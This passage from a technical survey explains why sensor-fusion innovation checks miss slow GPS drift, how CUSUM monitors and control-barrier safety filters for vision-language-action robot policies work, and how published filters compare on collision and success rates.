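ArduPilot's current filter extends the idea to other sensors. *EKF3 Affinity and Lane Switching* describes parallel filters, or lanes, that each have their own IMU and can have their own GPS receiver and magnetometer. Each lane's error score draws on the innovations of all its sensors, and the autopilot changes lanes when the score gets bad enough. This lets it switch away from a sensor that is noisy but has not failed outright.

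### A drift that passes the gate

Now suppose that the GPS error does not jump but grows northward by 0.1 m per update, perhaps because of a slowly worsening fault. The first innovation is 0.1 m. The filter moves the estimate by a fifth of that, the GPS position shifts by another 0.1 m, and the next innovation is

next ν = 0.8 × ν + 0.1

The innovation ν settles at 0.5 m, less than half a standard deviation, because each correction (0.2 × ν) then equals the new drift of 0.1 m. The test ratio never exceeds 0.09, well inside the range that both autopilots treat as healthy, yet after 100 updates the estimate is 9.6 m too far north. A controller that holds the estimate at the hover point would by then have flown the drone 9.6 m south.

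A tighter gate does not solve the problem. With normal noise, a gate of three standard deviations would reject about one reading in 180 during the drift, compared with one in 370 without it, so the estimate would follow the remaining readings almost as fast as before.

### Adding up the innovations

The drift shows up in the signs of the innovations. Noise pushes them north and south about equally often, so its effects largely cancel when the innovations are summed, while the drift keeps pushing them north. Over 100 updates, noise gives the sum a standard deviation of about 11 m, and the drift adds 48 m. Multiplying that 48 m by the gain of 0.2 gives the 9.6 m error in the estimate.

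A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, turns this into a running test. For northward drift, the monitor updates

C = max(0, previous C + ν − 0.25)

and raises an alarm when C passes a threshold. The 0.25 m is an allowance that pulls C back toward zero when the innovations average zero. Here it is half the innovation that the drift produces. A second sum with the sign of ν reversed covers drift to the south.

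The table follows the example without noise, for a threshold of 15 m.

| Update | GPS error (m) | Innovation (m) | Error of estimate (m) | CUSUM (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 4.6 | 10.7 |
| 68 | 6.8 | 0.50 | 6.4 | 15.2 (alarm) |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.50 | 9.6 | 23.2 |

The alarm comes at update 68, when the estimate is 6.4 m off, though noise can easily make it come 30 updates earlier or later. A threshold of 10 m would catch the drift 20 updates sooner, but by a standard approximation it would also raise a false alarm about every 430 updates instead of every 3,400. At five updates a second, even the higher threshold means a false alarm roughly every 11 minutes. An engineer would therefore probably have the alarm trigger a mild response, such as a comparison with another sensor, rather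 than an emergency landing.

Not every detector called CUSUM would detect this drift. Yoon and colleagues add up ν²/S, which discards the sign of ν, and keep only 15% of the previous total at each step. The drift raises the average of ν²/S from 1 to 1.2, so their total would barely change. *Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems* (Lee, Cho and Min, 2017) reports that its cumulative test caught a fault in a simulated car as soon as the fault began, but that fault was a sudden 10 m jump in the satellite position. Neither this simulation nor Yoon and colleagues' included a slow drift.

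### Wrong noise figures and wrong models

The gate's reliability depends on how accurate the filter's variances are. If the GPS noise has a standard deviation of 2 m but the filter is set to 1 m, a gate of three standard deviations will reject about 12% of good readings instead of 0.3%. If the actual standard deviation is 1 m but the filter is set to 2 m, its gate of five standard deviations widens to 10.6 m and accepts the 8 m jump.

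ArduPilot's early guide suggests estimating the noise from the innovations in past flight logs. If they stay within about 0.5 m, that is a good starting value. Like thresholds learned from past runs, this value is valid only while new flights resemble the old ones. GPS errors from signals reflected off buildings can last for many updates, which violates the assumption of independent noise and makes a CUSUM raise more false alarms than the calculation predicts.

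Engineers sometimes widen a gate to counter the effects of vibration. According to PX4's guide, vibration is the most common reason the height estimate drifts away from the sensor readings. The guide recommends first improving how the autopilot is mounted. Doubling the gate for the main height sensor also helps, but it makes the filter more sensitive to errors in pressure and GPS vertical speed.

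The filter can also reject a correct measurement. In one case from PX4's guide, a drone climbs a slope at a constant height above the ground. Its range finder correctly measures no change in the distance to the ground, but its accelerometers register a climb. Because the filter assumes flat ground, it treats the two readings as inconsistent and may reject the range finder's.

### Shared faults and missing references

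Parallel filters help only where they have different inputs. In ArduPilot's four-lane example, all lanes use the same barometer and airspeed sensor. PX4 fuses data from one barometer even if the drone carries several. It also uses one GPS receiver at a time and keeps the other as a backup for lost or degraded reception, so the second receiver does not continuously check the first. If the receiver in use drifts, the estimates from all the parallel filters drift with it and still agree.

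Separate sensors can share a fault too. Near the ground, a drone's propellers create a zone of high pressure beneath it, which makes the barometer report too low an altitude. In a flight log from PX4's guide, the reading dipped by about 6 m during landing. The error can make the drone climb when it should descend. A second barometer in the same airflow would probably give the same wrong reading. Similarly, if a learned policy and a monitor share one camera, a fault in that camera can affect both.

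With only two sources of information, the innovations cannot show which one is wrong. In the drift example, the GPS position moved north by 0.1 m per update while the prediction was correct. Suppose instead that the GPS is correct and the prediction slips south by 0.1 m per update. The innovations and the CUSUM are then identical to those in the drift example from the first update onward, but the estimate ends up only 0.4 m wrong because the GPS keeps correcting it. Dropping the GPS after the alarm would be right in the first case, but in the second it would remove the only correct source. A third source, such as a camera that recognises landmarks, could show which of the two is wrong.

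At start-up, a system may have no reference to check a measurement against. PX4 accepts GPS data after the receiver has met a set of minimum requirements for 10 seconds, including at least six satellites and a reported horizontal error below 3 m. These checks rely largely on the receiver's own output. According to PX4's guide, the software cannot detect a false position at this stage because it has no reference, so the operator has to notice the error on the map.

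Deliberate interference can also corrupt a fusion filter's estimate. Yoon and colleagues describe defences that inspect the raw signal at the antenna, for example with an antenna array. These defences do not depend on the innovation, but they usually require changes to the receiver's hardware or low-level software.

### After a rejection

When the filter rejects a measurement, it continues with the prediction alone, so P grows and the gate widens. In the example, P rises by 0.05 m² with each rejection. If the GPS position stays 8 m away, the filter rejects 27 readings in a row. By the 28th, P has reached 1.6 m², the gate has widened to 8.06 m, and the reading passes. The gain is now 0.62, so the estimate jumps by 4.9 m. The jump helps if the GPS was right, but it does harm if the receiver is still faulty.

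Autopilots therefore have explicit rules for persistent disagreements. ArduPilot's early filter initially ignored a jump in GPS position, then accepted it if it lasted. If the jump exceeded a set size, the filter subtracted it from the GPS readings and let this correction fade, so the drone moved gradually to the new position.

PX4 offers two modes for handling GPS. The default mode is designed for GPS that is generally reliable. If the filter's estimate disagrees with GPS for a long time, the filter resets its position to the GPS reading unless it has another source of position. The dead-reckoning mode, named after navigation from one's own measured motion, is designed for flights where GPS may be lost permanently. It permits the reset only if no other source of position or velocity is available, and it stops using both GPS height and horizontal position when either fails its check. An operator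 who expects interference has reason to choose this mode. PX4's guide warns that in the default mode, switching on a faulty GPS during flight makes the vehicle reset to the false position.

### How long inertial navigation lasts

Without GPS or a substitute, small IMU errors soon become large position errors. If the estimated tilt is wrong by half a degree, the software treats part of gravity as a horizontal acceleration of 9.81 × sin 0.5° = 0.086 m/s². The position error is half this acceleration times the square of the elapsed time, which gives 1.1 m after 5 seconds, 4.3 m after 10 and 39 m after 30. ArduPilot's early guide gives the usable time as "a few seconds".

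Yoon and colleagues prove that in the standard model of a drone, the error variance grows without limit once the only sensors left are relative ones, which measure changes in position. Shifting the whole flight path by 10 m would not change any IMU reading, so the IMU cannot correct such a shift. A camera that measures speed over the ground cannot correct it either. It can extend the usable time considerably, but a constant speed error of 0.1 m/s still adds 6 m of position error per minute. An arm bolted to a counter does not have this problem with its own position, because its sensors measure the joint angles directly.

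To plan around the limit, Yoon and colleagues define the escape time, the period after an alarm during which the error stays within a chosen tolerance with a chosen confidence. The filter can compute it at the moment of the alarm because the growth of P does not depend on future measurements. In their simulation, the escape time was 2.9 seconds at 99% confidence. *A Safety Constrained Control Framework for UAVs in GPS Denied Environment* (Wan, Kim and colleagues, 2019) reports 12.5 seconds, with different noise levels and a larger tolerance. Engineers therefore have to calculate the escape time for their own sensors, and the result is only as reliable as the noise variances they supply.

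When PX4 loses GPS and has no other source of position or velocity, its filter assumes that the vehicle is still at its last known position. In a simulated flight in the PX4 guide, the filter switched to this assumption 10 seconds after the GPS signal disappeared. The assumption may suit a hovering drone, but it is false for a moving one.

Wan and colleagues use the escape time as a deadline for a separate emergency controller. After the alarm, the software stops using GPS for control, estimates which area the interference affects, and plans a path that leaves the area before the deadline. The simulated drone has a top speed of 5 m/s, so it can fly at most 62.5 m in 12.5 seconds. In a harder test, the interference began when the drone was already close to its source, and the drone left the area 1.1 seconds after the deadline.

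## Safety filters: keeping commands within a safe set

A safety filter can change the robot's command, which an alarm from an innovation test does not. To do this, the filter needs a definition of the safe states and a limit on how fast the robot may approach their boundary. Many filters for learned policies get both from a control barrier function, which turns a rule about positions, such as "stay 5 cm from the glass", into a limit on the next velocity command.

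### The barrier condition

The designer chooses a function h that is negative in unsafe states and zero or positive in safe ones. The safe set is every state x with

h(x) ≥ 0

An arm that never moved closer to anything could do no work, so the filter lets h fall but limits how fast:

ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the safe set, α(h) is large and h can decrease quickly. At the boundary, α(h) is zero and h cannot decrease, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. If the robot starts outside the set, α(h) is negative and h must increase.

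For an arm that accepts velocity commands, ḣ is a weighted sum of the components of the command u, plus a term for any motion of the obstacle. The filter looks for the command closest to the policy's own that satisfies the condition:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

A problem of this form, with a squared distance and linear limits, is a quadratic programme, which a computer can usually solve within milliseconds. With a single constraint, the filter removes just enough of the component of the command that lowers h to satisfy it.

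### A speed limit near the glass

Suppose the glass now stands 10 cm from the mug, the gripper is 20 cm from the glass, and the operator wants a margin of 5 cm. Then h is the distance minus the margin, 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 m. If the gripper approaches the glass at speed v, ḣ = −v. With α(h) = 2h, the condition becomes

v ≤ 2 × 0.15 = 0.30 m/s

If the policy commands 0.50 m/s toward the glass and 0.10 m/s upward, the filter cuts the speed toward the glass to 0.30 m/s and leaves the upward speed unchanged. At a distance of 10 cm, the cap is 0.10 m/s, and at 5 cm it is zero.

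An approaching obstacle lowers h even when the arm stands still. If a hand approaches the gripper at 0.30 m/s, the condition becomes v + 0.30 ≤ 2h. At h = 0.15 m, the gripper may no longer move toward the hand. At h = 0.10 m, it has to back away at 0.10 m/s or faster.

The choice of α depends on how hard the arm can brake. With α(h) = 2h, the filter begins to slow a 0.50 m/s approach when h is 25 cm, and the arm never has to decelerate at more than 1 m/s². With α(h) = 10h, the filter does not slow the same approach until h is 5 cm, but the arm then has to decelerate at 5 m/s². The second setting interferes less with the policy, but it is safe only on an arm that can brake that hard.

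The filter also has to run often enough. If α(h) = kh and the arm holds each command for T seconds, the fastest permitted approach reduces the margin h by khT, so h stays non-negative only if kT is at most 1. With k = 2, the longest safe interval is half a second, the length of the action chunk in the earlier mug example. With k = 10, it is a tenth of a second, so one check at the start of the chunk would not be enough.

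### Allowing for measurement error

Now suppose the camera overstates the distance by 10 cm, so it reports 20 cm when the glass is 10 cm away. The filter allows 0.30 m/s, but the correct cap is 2 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.10 m/s. If the error persists, the camera still reports 10 cm when the gripper reaches the glass, and the filter lets the gripper hit it at 0.10 m/s. A log of the run would show a positive h throughout.

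A measurement-robust barrier subtracts a bound on the error. If the reported distance is never wrong by more than ε, the true h is at least the estimate ĥ minus ε, so the filter requires

v ≤ 2 × (ĥ − ε)

With ε = 0.10 m, the speed cap at a reported distance of 20 cm is 0.10 m/s, which is correct in the worst case. If the camera's reading is accurate, however, this cap is only a third of the necessary limit. The gripper also stops 15 cm from the glass, so it can't reach a mug 10 cm from the glass. With a better camera and ε = 0.04 m, the gripper could come within 9 cm and pick up the mug.

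In more than one dimension, a wrong position estimate also gives the filter a wrong direction to the glass. The general version of the filter therefore subtracts a second term that grows with the commanded speed. Dean, Taylor and colleagues proposed this version in 2020 for robots with learned perception. The second term also slows fast sideways motion near the glass, and it makes the optimisation somewhat harder to solve than a quadratic programme.

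A fusion filter can provide ε, for example as three standard deviations of its position estimate. That bound covers the noise in the filter's model but not a fault such as the slow GPS drift, which leaves the filter's variance unchanged.

### Keeping the target in view

In visual servoing, the interaction matrix supplies the weights that the barrier condition needs. To keep a point from crossing the right edge of the image at x_max, the designer sets h = x_max − x. Since ẋ is the matrix's first row times the camera velocity, the condition is

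ẋ ≤ α(x_max − x)

Suppose the edge is at 0.5, the point is at 0.4 and α(h) = 2h. The point may drift outward at no more than 0.2 per second. At a depth of 20 cm, sliding the camera left at speed w shifts the point right at w/0.20, so w can be at most 4 cm/s. If the software assumes a depth of 60 cm, it allows 12 cm/s, and the point can move at three times the permitted rate. Each point needs one constraint for each of the four edges, so four points need 16 constraints.

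To prevent occlusion, the filter must keep a gap in the image between the target and whatever might cover it. Suppose the mug's label is 20 cm from the camera, and the rim of the glass, 10 cm from the camera, appears just to the left of the label. When the camera slides left at speed w, the rim shifts right at 10w and the label at 5w, so the gap shrinks at 5w. If the gap exceeds its margin by 0.08, the filter limits w to 2 × 0.08 / 5 = 0.032 m/s. Turning the camera barely changes the gap. The filter needs both depths to calculate the limit. If a person's sleeve is in the way instead of a glass, it also needs the sleeve's velocity.

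A filter can prevent a bad motion without making the task succeed. In the upside-down label example, a limit on the camera's distance would stop the retreat, but the servoing law would keep commanding the arm to retreat, so the arm would stay still at the limit.

### Finding the obstacles for a VLA

The designer of a visual servoing system chooses which points to track, but a vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs only motions. A safety filter for a VLA must therefore get the obstacles' locations from another source and know which object the gripper is allowed to touch.

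*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter called AEGIS. A vision-language model first uses the instruction and an image to identify the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. A detector finds the object in the image, and depth readings from two viewpoints turn that region into a cloud of 3D points. The software discards the farthest 20% as outliers and fits the smallest ellipsoid around the main cluster. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and h is based on the gap between the two. The correction takes 0.356 milliseconds per step, excluding the object identification and detection at the start of a run.

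AEGIS does not protect the rest of the arm or track moving obstacles. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) addresses both limitations. Five ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, each with its own constraint in a single optimisation. Every fifth control step, the software measures how far small patches of the obstacle have moved in the image and shifts the obstacle's ellipsoid to match. On a laptop processor, the barrier calculation takes at most 2.2 ms in 99% of steps and the tracking 3.6 ms. Naming and detecting the obstacle take about 1.6 seconds, which is too slow to repeat in the control loop.

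A third filter, KNOWS, gets the target from the policy itself. VLAs contain many attention heads, small components that weight some parts of the input more heavily than others. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Model Already Knows* that one head in the VLA π0.5 concentrates on the object that the arm is approaching. At each step, their software outlines every movable object and treats the one with the most attention for its size as the target and the others as obstacles. If no object has a clear lead, it treats all of them as obstacles. The process takes 49.3 ms on average, just under the 50 ms between commands at 20 Hz. The method also has a shared-fault problem, because if the policy heads for the wrong object, the filter will probably exempt that object from protection.

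*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) represents obstacles with a grid instead of an ellipsoid for each one. It divides the workspace into small cells and uses depth sensors to mark which are occupied. It then computes h by solving Poisson's equation with h fixed at zero on every obstacle surface, so that h rises smoothly from the surfaces into free space. The filter applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm and adds points on any object the gripper picks up. An update takes 262 ms with 1 cm cells throughout, but only 8.5 ms with 3 cm cells for the whole workspace and 1 cm cells just around the task.

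These filters check each command just before the arm executes it. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes barrier post-processing of whole action chunks on a real robot. A chunk-level filter can check every planned position before the arm starts to move, but it cannot react again until the next chunk. Wilkinson and colleagues cite this delay as their reason for filtering individual actions.

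### Collision and success rates

Hu and colleagues also made SafeLIBERO, the test shared by the four step-by-step filters. It adds an obstacle to 16 simulated LIBERO tasks. Each task has two versions, one with the obstacle near the target object and one with it in the arm's path. Each version is run 50 times, for a total of 1,600 runs. A collision does not end a run, so a policy can knock over the obstacle and still succeed. The table gives the rates for π0.5 without and with each filter. The rates for KNOWS are averages of the published results for the static tasks.

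| Filter | Parts it guards | Collisions | Task success | Delay per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS (Hu and colleagues) | Gripper | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% | 0.4 ms |
| KNOWS (Park and colleagues) | Gripper | 82.3% → 27.4% | 56.4% → 69.3% | 49.3 ms |
| Multi-link (Agarwal) | Gripper, wrist, forearm | 83.4% → 27.0% | 60.0% → 60.3% | 2.2 ms, plus 3.6 ms every fifth step |
| VLPSA (Wilkinson and colleagues) | Whole arm and held object | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% | 8.5 ms |

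The rows are only roughly comparable. Agarwal counts a collision whenever the obstacle moves more than 1 mm, even if the robot did not touch it, while Wilkinson and colleagues exclude contacts in which the visible shapes do not overlap. The computers also differ. But two other groups ran AEGIS and got similar results. Agarwal measured collisions in 30.8% of runs and success in 64.9%. Wilkinson and colleagues, who gave AEGIS the true identity of the obstacle, measured 27.0% and 68.1%.

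The filters differ more when obstacles move. Park and colleagues added obstacles that move into the arm's way for 1.5 seconds. On average, π0.5 collided in 76% of these runs without a filter, 71% with a filter that used only the obstacle's starting position, and 27% with KNOWS, which updates the positions at every step.

Agarwal tested six hazard conditions, five with motion at 5 cm/s, and collisions fell from 65.6% to 27.3%. AEGIS had a collision rate of 35.7% here, much better than the fixed-position filter in the other test. In half of Agarwal's conditions, the hazard moves away and stays away, which probably makes an outdated position less harmful.

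There is far less evidence from real arms. Agarwal reports 32 runs on a small tabletop arm. The arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 runs without the filter and 3 of 16 with it, and completed the task in 13 and 11 runs respectively. Hu and colleagues show their real-arm comparison on video, and Wilkinson and colleagues demonstrate their filter while a person and a ball repeatedly enter the workspace. Neither group gives collision rates for these trials.

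### What the guarantee assumes

Every filter in the table still allowed collisions, even though the barrier condition comes with a mathematical guarantee of safety. That guarantee holds only if the filter has the correct state, dynamics and constraint, the optimisation has a solution, and the loop is fast enough.

Hu and colleagues attribute their remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, such as naming the wrong obstacle or fitting an ellipsoid that is too small, and some to unguarded parts of the arm. Agarwal's experiments give a rough estimate of how much each cause contributes. With camera-based perception and only the gripper guarded, the arm collided in 31.3% of static runs. Exact obstacle geometry reduced this to 21.9%, so perception errors explain less than a third of the collisions in that set-up. Guarding the wrist and forearm as well reduced the rate to 14.4%.

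Objects in the gripper may cause many of the remaining collisions. Agarwal's ellipsoids do not include these objects, and when Wilkinson and colleagues removed the held object from their filter, the collision rate rose from 8.8% to 23.3%.

Small position errors had little effect. The filter kept 92% of its benefit when Agarwal deliberately shifted the obstacle's ellipsoid by 2.5 cm, and 73% when the shift was 5 cm. It kept only 28% when the obstacle moved 5 cm and the ellipsoid did not. None of the four filters in the table subtracts an explicit bound on measurement error. Wilkinson and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the map never understates an obstacle's extent, and that condition fails when there are objects no sensor can see.

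The filter's model of the arm's dynamics can be wrong even when its map is right. The controller below the VLA determines how the joints produce a commanded gripper motion, so the forearm can move differently than the filter predicted. Contact makes this worse because an arm pushing against something no longer follows its velocity commands.

A filter can also correctly enforce the wrong constraint. In six of Agarwal's 624 runs with one type of hazard motion, the vision-language model gave the same plausible but wrong name, and the filter guarded a different object. The average collision rate did not change, so the fault would not have shown up in a summary of the results.

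Constraints can conflict. Suppose the gripper is between the glass and an approaching hand, with 5 cm of margin on each side. The glass constraint limits the gripper's speed toward the glass to 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 m/s. If the hand approaches at 0.30 m/s, the hand constraint requires the gripper to move toward the glass at 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 m/s or more. No command satisfies both constraints, so the optimisation has no solution.

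The filters respond to this differently. KNOWS commands a stop, though stopping would not satisfy the constraint for the hand either. Agarwal's current version logs the problem and executes the policy's original command, which leaves the arm unprotected when its constraints are hardest to meet. The alternative would be a certified fallback controller.

Finally, the loop has to update the obstacle's position often enough to track its movement. In Agarwal's tests, updating the hazard's position once a second worked about as well as updating it at every step, but that hazard moved at only 5 cm/s. A hand at 0.30 m/s covers 6 cm in a fifth of a second, which is more than the margin around the glass. The arm can't avoid very fast obstacles even with instant updates, because it would have to exceed its speed limit.

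### Learning the safe set inside a world model

Some failures, such as spilling the contents of a bag, are hard to describe as a distance between shapes. A latent safety filter instead learns the safe set from camera images. It uses a world model, a network that compresses each image into a list of numbers called the latent state z and predicts how z will change after a given action.

The designer also needs a margin ℓ(z) that is negative in failed states. Leaving out a discount factor that helps with training, the filter learns a value

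V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(next z) }

V is the worst margin the robot would reach if it did everything it could to avoid failure from now on. A negative V means the robot can no longer avoid failing, even if it has not failed yet.

Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, test this on a simulated car that drives at a fixed 1 m/s and turns at up to 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 1/1.25 = 0.8 m. If the car heads straight for the centre of a forbidden circle of radius 0.5 m, it must start turning at least √(1.3² − 0.8²) = 1.02 m from the centre to miss the circle. At 0.8 m from the centre, the car is still 30 cm outside the circle, but V is already negative. A speed limit based on distance would not help, because this car cannot slow down.

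Earlier latent filters learned one fixed kind of failure. With AnySafe, the user supplies a picture of what must not happen, such as sweets lying in a certain part of a table. The software compares the current latent state with the picture's and treats high similarity as failure. During training, any recorded image can serve as the forbidden picture, so a new picture does not require retraining the robot.

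The similarity measure needs its own training. In the car test, the filter's average accuracy over safe and unsafe states rose from 75.5% with the world model's raw similarities to 94.2% after the measure was trained on known car positions. The filter's avoidance policy kept the car safe for 92.4% of 250 safe starting states, compared with 90.8% for a similar filter that had learned only one forbidden region.

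A conformal threshold determines when two images are similar enough to be treated as the same failure. Agrawal and colleagues collect pairs of images that show the same failure and set the threshold so that it recognises at least 90% of new pairs like them. Here the threshold bounds the share of missed failures, not the false-alarm rate. The bound applies to the similarity measure, but the filter acts on V, which reinforcement learning only approximates.

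AnySafe tested its filter on a real Franka arm by replaying 30 recorded sweeps that pushed objects toward a forbidden region. With the filter on, the objects came too close less than 2% of the time. A person had steered the sweeps by remote control, so the experiment does not show how the filter works with a VLA. When V gets too low, AnySafe replaces the whole command with one from its avoidance policy, which makes it closer to a fallback controller than to a filter that finds the nearest safe command.

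The forbidden picture has to resemble images from the world model's training data. To accept a sentence such as "keep the sweets off the left side" instead of a picture, the software would have to map the sentence to the images it describes. It would probably also need a new threshold, because the old one is valid only for pairs of images like those in the calibration set.

### Success after a correction

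One objection to filters is that they push a policy into states it never encountered in training. Hu and colleagues saw this happen with a robot arm. After avoiding an obstacle, the arm sometimes ended up higher above the table than in almost all the training data, moved erratically and never returned to the task.

This does not appear to be the main effect of filtering, because success rates in the static tests rose with three of the four filters and stayed about the same with Agarwal's. A filter also prevents failures, because an unfiltered arm often knocks over an obstacle that then hides or blocks the target. An average success rate combines the two effects.

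Reductions in task success are clearer in the results for particular groups of tasks. On SafeLIBERO's long tasks, which chain several goals, AEGIS reduced success from 54.3% to 46.3%. Wilkinson and colleagues found no such drop when they ran AEGIS on the same tasks with slightly different success criteria and a faster controller. Their own filter raised success on the long tasks from 39.5% to 53.0% but lowered it from 49.5% to 39.0% on tasks that vary the target object.

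KNOWS also reduced success on the long tasks, from 58.5% to 49.0% with the obstacle near the target and from 47.0% to 35.0% with it in the arm's path. But when Park and colleagues ran the same policy with a filter that guarded only the true obstacle, success did not fall, so the loss seems to come more from guarding too many objects than from filtering itself. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which the policy repeatedly commands the robot to pick up an object that the filter prevents it from touching.

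In Agarwal's static runs, the unfiltered arm avoided the obstacle but failed the task in 1.5% of all runs, or 9% of those without a collision. With the filter guarding the wrist and forearm, those figures rose to 21.9% and 29%. The comparison is somewhat biased against the filter, because the few runs that avoid the obstacle without it are probably the easy ones.

An unfamiliar state is only one possible cause of these failures. Another is that the obstacle may block the direct path, and the policy cannot plan the detour that the arm needs. Researchers could distinguish between these causes by removing the obstacle and starting the unfiltered policy from the states that the filter produced. If the policy still failed, the unfamiliar state would be the cause.

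Policies can also stall near obstacles without any filter. Cui and colleagues trained π0.5 on demonstrations from a set of 19,664, all collision-free. On their easiest tabletop avoidance tasks, it collided in 2.7% of runs and succeeded in 58.0%, so about 39% of runs failed without a collision. They attribute such failures partly to the arm halting or swinging back and forth until time ran out, and partly to it reaching for the wrong object. Training on a filter's corrections might reduce failures caused by unfamiliar states, but it would also change the policy that the filter supervises.

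## Which assumptions fail for learned policies

Classical checks from visual servoing and sensor fusion assume five things: the controller has an explicitly defined error, a model predicts the next measurement, engineers know the noise, they can inspect the estimate separately from the controller, and the controller stays the same. A vision-language-action model (VLA) undermines all five to some degree, but some checks are less affected because they never depended on the policy, and researchers have found partial substitutes for others.

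### A declared error

A visual servoing controller computes the error e = s − s* between current and desired image features in every frame, and a monitor needs this error to recognise a local minimum. A vision-language-action (VLA) model receives an instruction such as "pick up the mug" and returns motions but no s*, so the monitor cannot compute the error. If the arm stops, the command alone does not show whether it has finished, is waiting for a hand to move away, or is stuck.

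A monitor can use a second network to score the robot's progress from camera images. *CriticHack* (2026) tested one such reward model, Robometer, on 20,992 robot runs. Its average score was 0.65 for successes and 0.14 for most failures, but 0.70 for failures involving the wrong object. Its AUROC for telling successes from wrong-object failures was 0.37, which is worse than guessing. If the task were to pick up a mug, a monitor built on Robometer could score an arm holding a glass higher than one holding the mug.

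A learned controller can also keep an explicit goal. *DiffusionVS* (Cui, He and Chen, 2026) trained a diffusion policy, a network that turns random numbers into a sequence of commands through repeated small corrections. The policy takes the current and desired image coordinates of a printed tag's four corners and outputs a short series of camera velocities. During training, it imitated a servoing law that had the exact 3D positions from the simulator, but in use it needs no depth measurement.

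All 100 simulated test runs succeeded, as did 28 of 30 on a real arm. A similar network that predicted each velocity in one step, without the repeated corrections, failed all 30 of its runs on the real arm, either oscillating around the target or moving away from it.

The classical stability proofs do not apply to DiffusionVS, because a network replaces the formula they analyse. Without access to the network, a monitor can still check that the error shrinks, count the visible corners and recognise a stall. However, the pose error can still be large when the image error is small. A real run counted as a success if the corners' total error was under 15 pixels after 100 steps, but the camera's final position was off by 6.2 cm on average.

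The method also needs someone to supply the desired coordinates. An engineer can record the goal view of a tag, but an instruction such as "tidy the kitchen" does not specify where any corner should appear in the image.

### Controllers written by coding agents

Another way to keep the error explicit is to have an AI system write the controller as ordinary code. *BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on household tasks for a simulated humanoid. In each session, the agent received one human demonstration and a limited number of simulator steps, and wrote a control program. The program then ran on 100 unseen versions of the scene without calling a language model. A separate, fixed controller handled walking and balance.

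One of Astra's programs, for touching a red sphere, is a simple form of image-based servoing. It finds the largest red region in a wrist camera's 84 × 84 image and compares the region's centre (x, y) with the point (42, 42). Ten times a second, it adjusts two shoulder joints, in radians:

change in pitch = 0.001 × (y − 42)

change in yaw = 0.0012 × (42 − x)

If the sphere is 20 pixels right of centre, the yaw target changes by 0.024 radians, or 1.4°. The program caps both changes and uses no depth or interaction matrix. The robot walks forward only while the sphere is in view, near the centre and not yet too large in the image. The program succeeded in all 100 test scenes.

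An engineer can read the error, the gains and the stopping rule from this code and write a monitor for each. The engineer can also see that the code identifies the target only by colour, so the hand would move toward a larger red object instead.

In 22 of Opus's 27 programs, the arm dimensions match an older public description of the robot, which Opus had recalled from its training. Two of the seven joint offsets differ from the simulator's, by 1 cm and 5 mm. A reviewer can find this error by comparing the code with the current description, but can't do the same with a neural network because no line in its weights states the arm's dimensions.

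The results varied widely between sessions, as these success rates show:

| Task | Opus 5.5, three sessions | Astra, three sessions | π0.5, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a sphere with either hand | 100%, 100%, 100% | 75%, 97%, 95% | 90% |
| Close the dishwasher | 0%, 0%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 79% |
| Load cups | 83%, 1%, 1% | 18%, 16%, 30% | 92% |
| Move a plate | 21%, 15%, 23% | 36%, 2%, 4% | 65% |

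Over nine tasks, the VLA π0.5 averaged 75%, Astra 65% and Opus 61%. The programs were weakest at grasping and placing objects. In a separate set of sessions, Zhang and colleagues gave Astra sharper images, camera calibration and software for computing joint angles. Its average rose from 53% to 76%. Reaching changed little, but opening drawers and loading cups improved substantially.

Readable code does not always contain an error signal to monitor. For example, Astra's drawer-closing programs replay a fixed sequence of joint positions without using the cameras. All of these results come from simulation, so it is unknown how well the programs cope with real lighting and contact.

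### A prediction of the next measurement

The image-motion residual and the innovation both compare a measurement with a prediction. A VLA normally outputs only actions, so it gives a monitor no predicted image to compare with the next observed one.

However, the camera's geometry doesn't depend on the controller. When a wrist camera moves, a stationary point shifts in the image as the interaction matrix predicts. An engineer could therefore track points on the counter, measure their depth and compute the residual while a VLA controls the arm. The residual would reveal a crooked camera or a sliding mug, but not that the arm is wrongly reaching for the glass, because a wrong command moves the image as predictably as a correct one. Some researchers instead use a learned world model as the predictor, as *MAIA* (2026) does for contact forces.

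The strongest reply comes from the robot's body. Whatever network chooses the motion, the joints obey

M q̈ + C q̇ + g = τ + τ_ext

Here q is the vector of joint angles, M the arm's inertia matrix, C q̇ the torques that depend on joint velocity, g the torque needed to hold the arm against gravity, τ the motor torque, and τ_ext the unknown torque from outside contact. Solving for τ_ext directly would require the joint accelerations, which are noisy when computed from measured angles.

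A momentum observer avoids this by tracking the arm's momentum, p = M q̇. The rate at which M changes equals C + Cᵀ, so

ṗ = τ + τ_ext + Cᵀq̇ − g

The observer integrates this equation with its own estimate r in place of τ_ext and compares the result with the measured momentum:

r = K [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫ (τ + Cᵀq̇ − g + r) dt ]

Differentiating gives ṙ = K(τ_ext − r), so r follows the external torque with a delay of about 1/K. *Steerable and Reactive Grasping Through Modular Design with a Three-Point Interface* (2026) uses this observer to detect when each robot finger makes contact.

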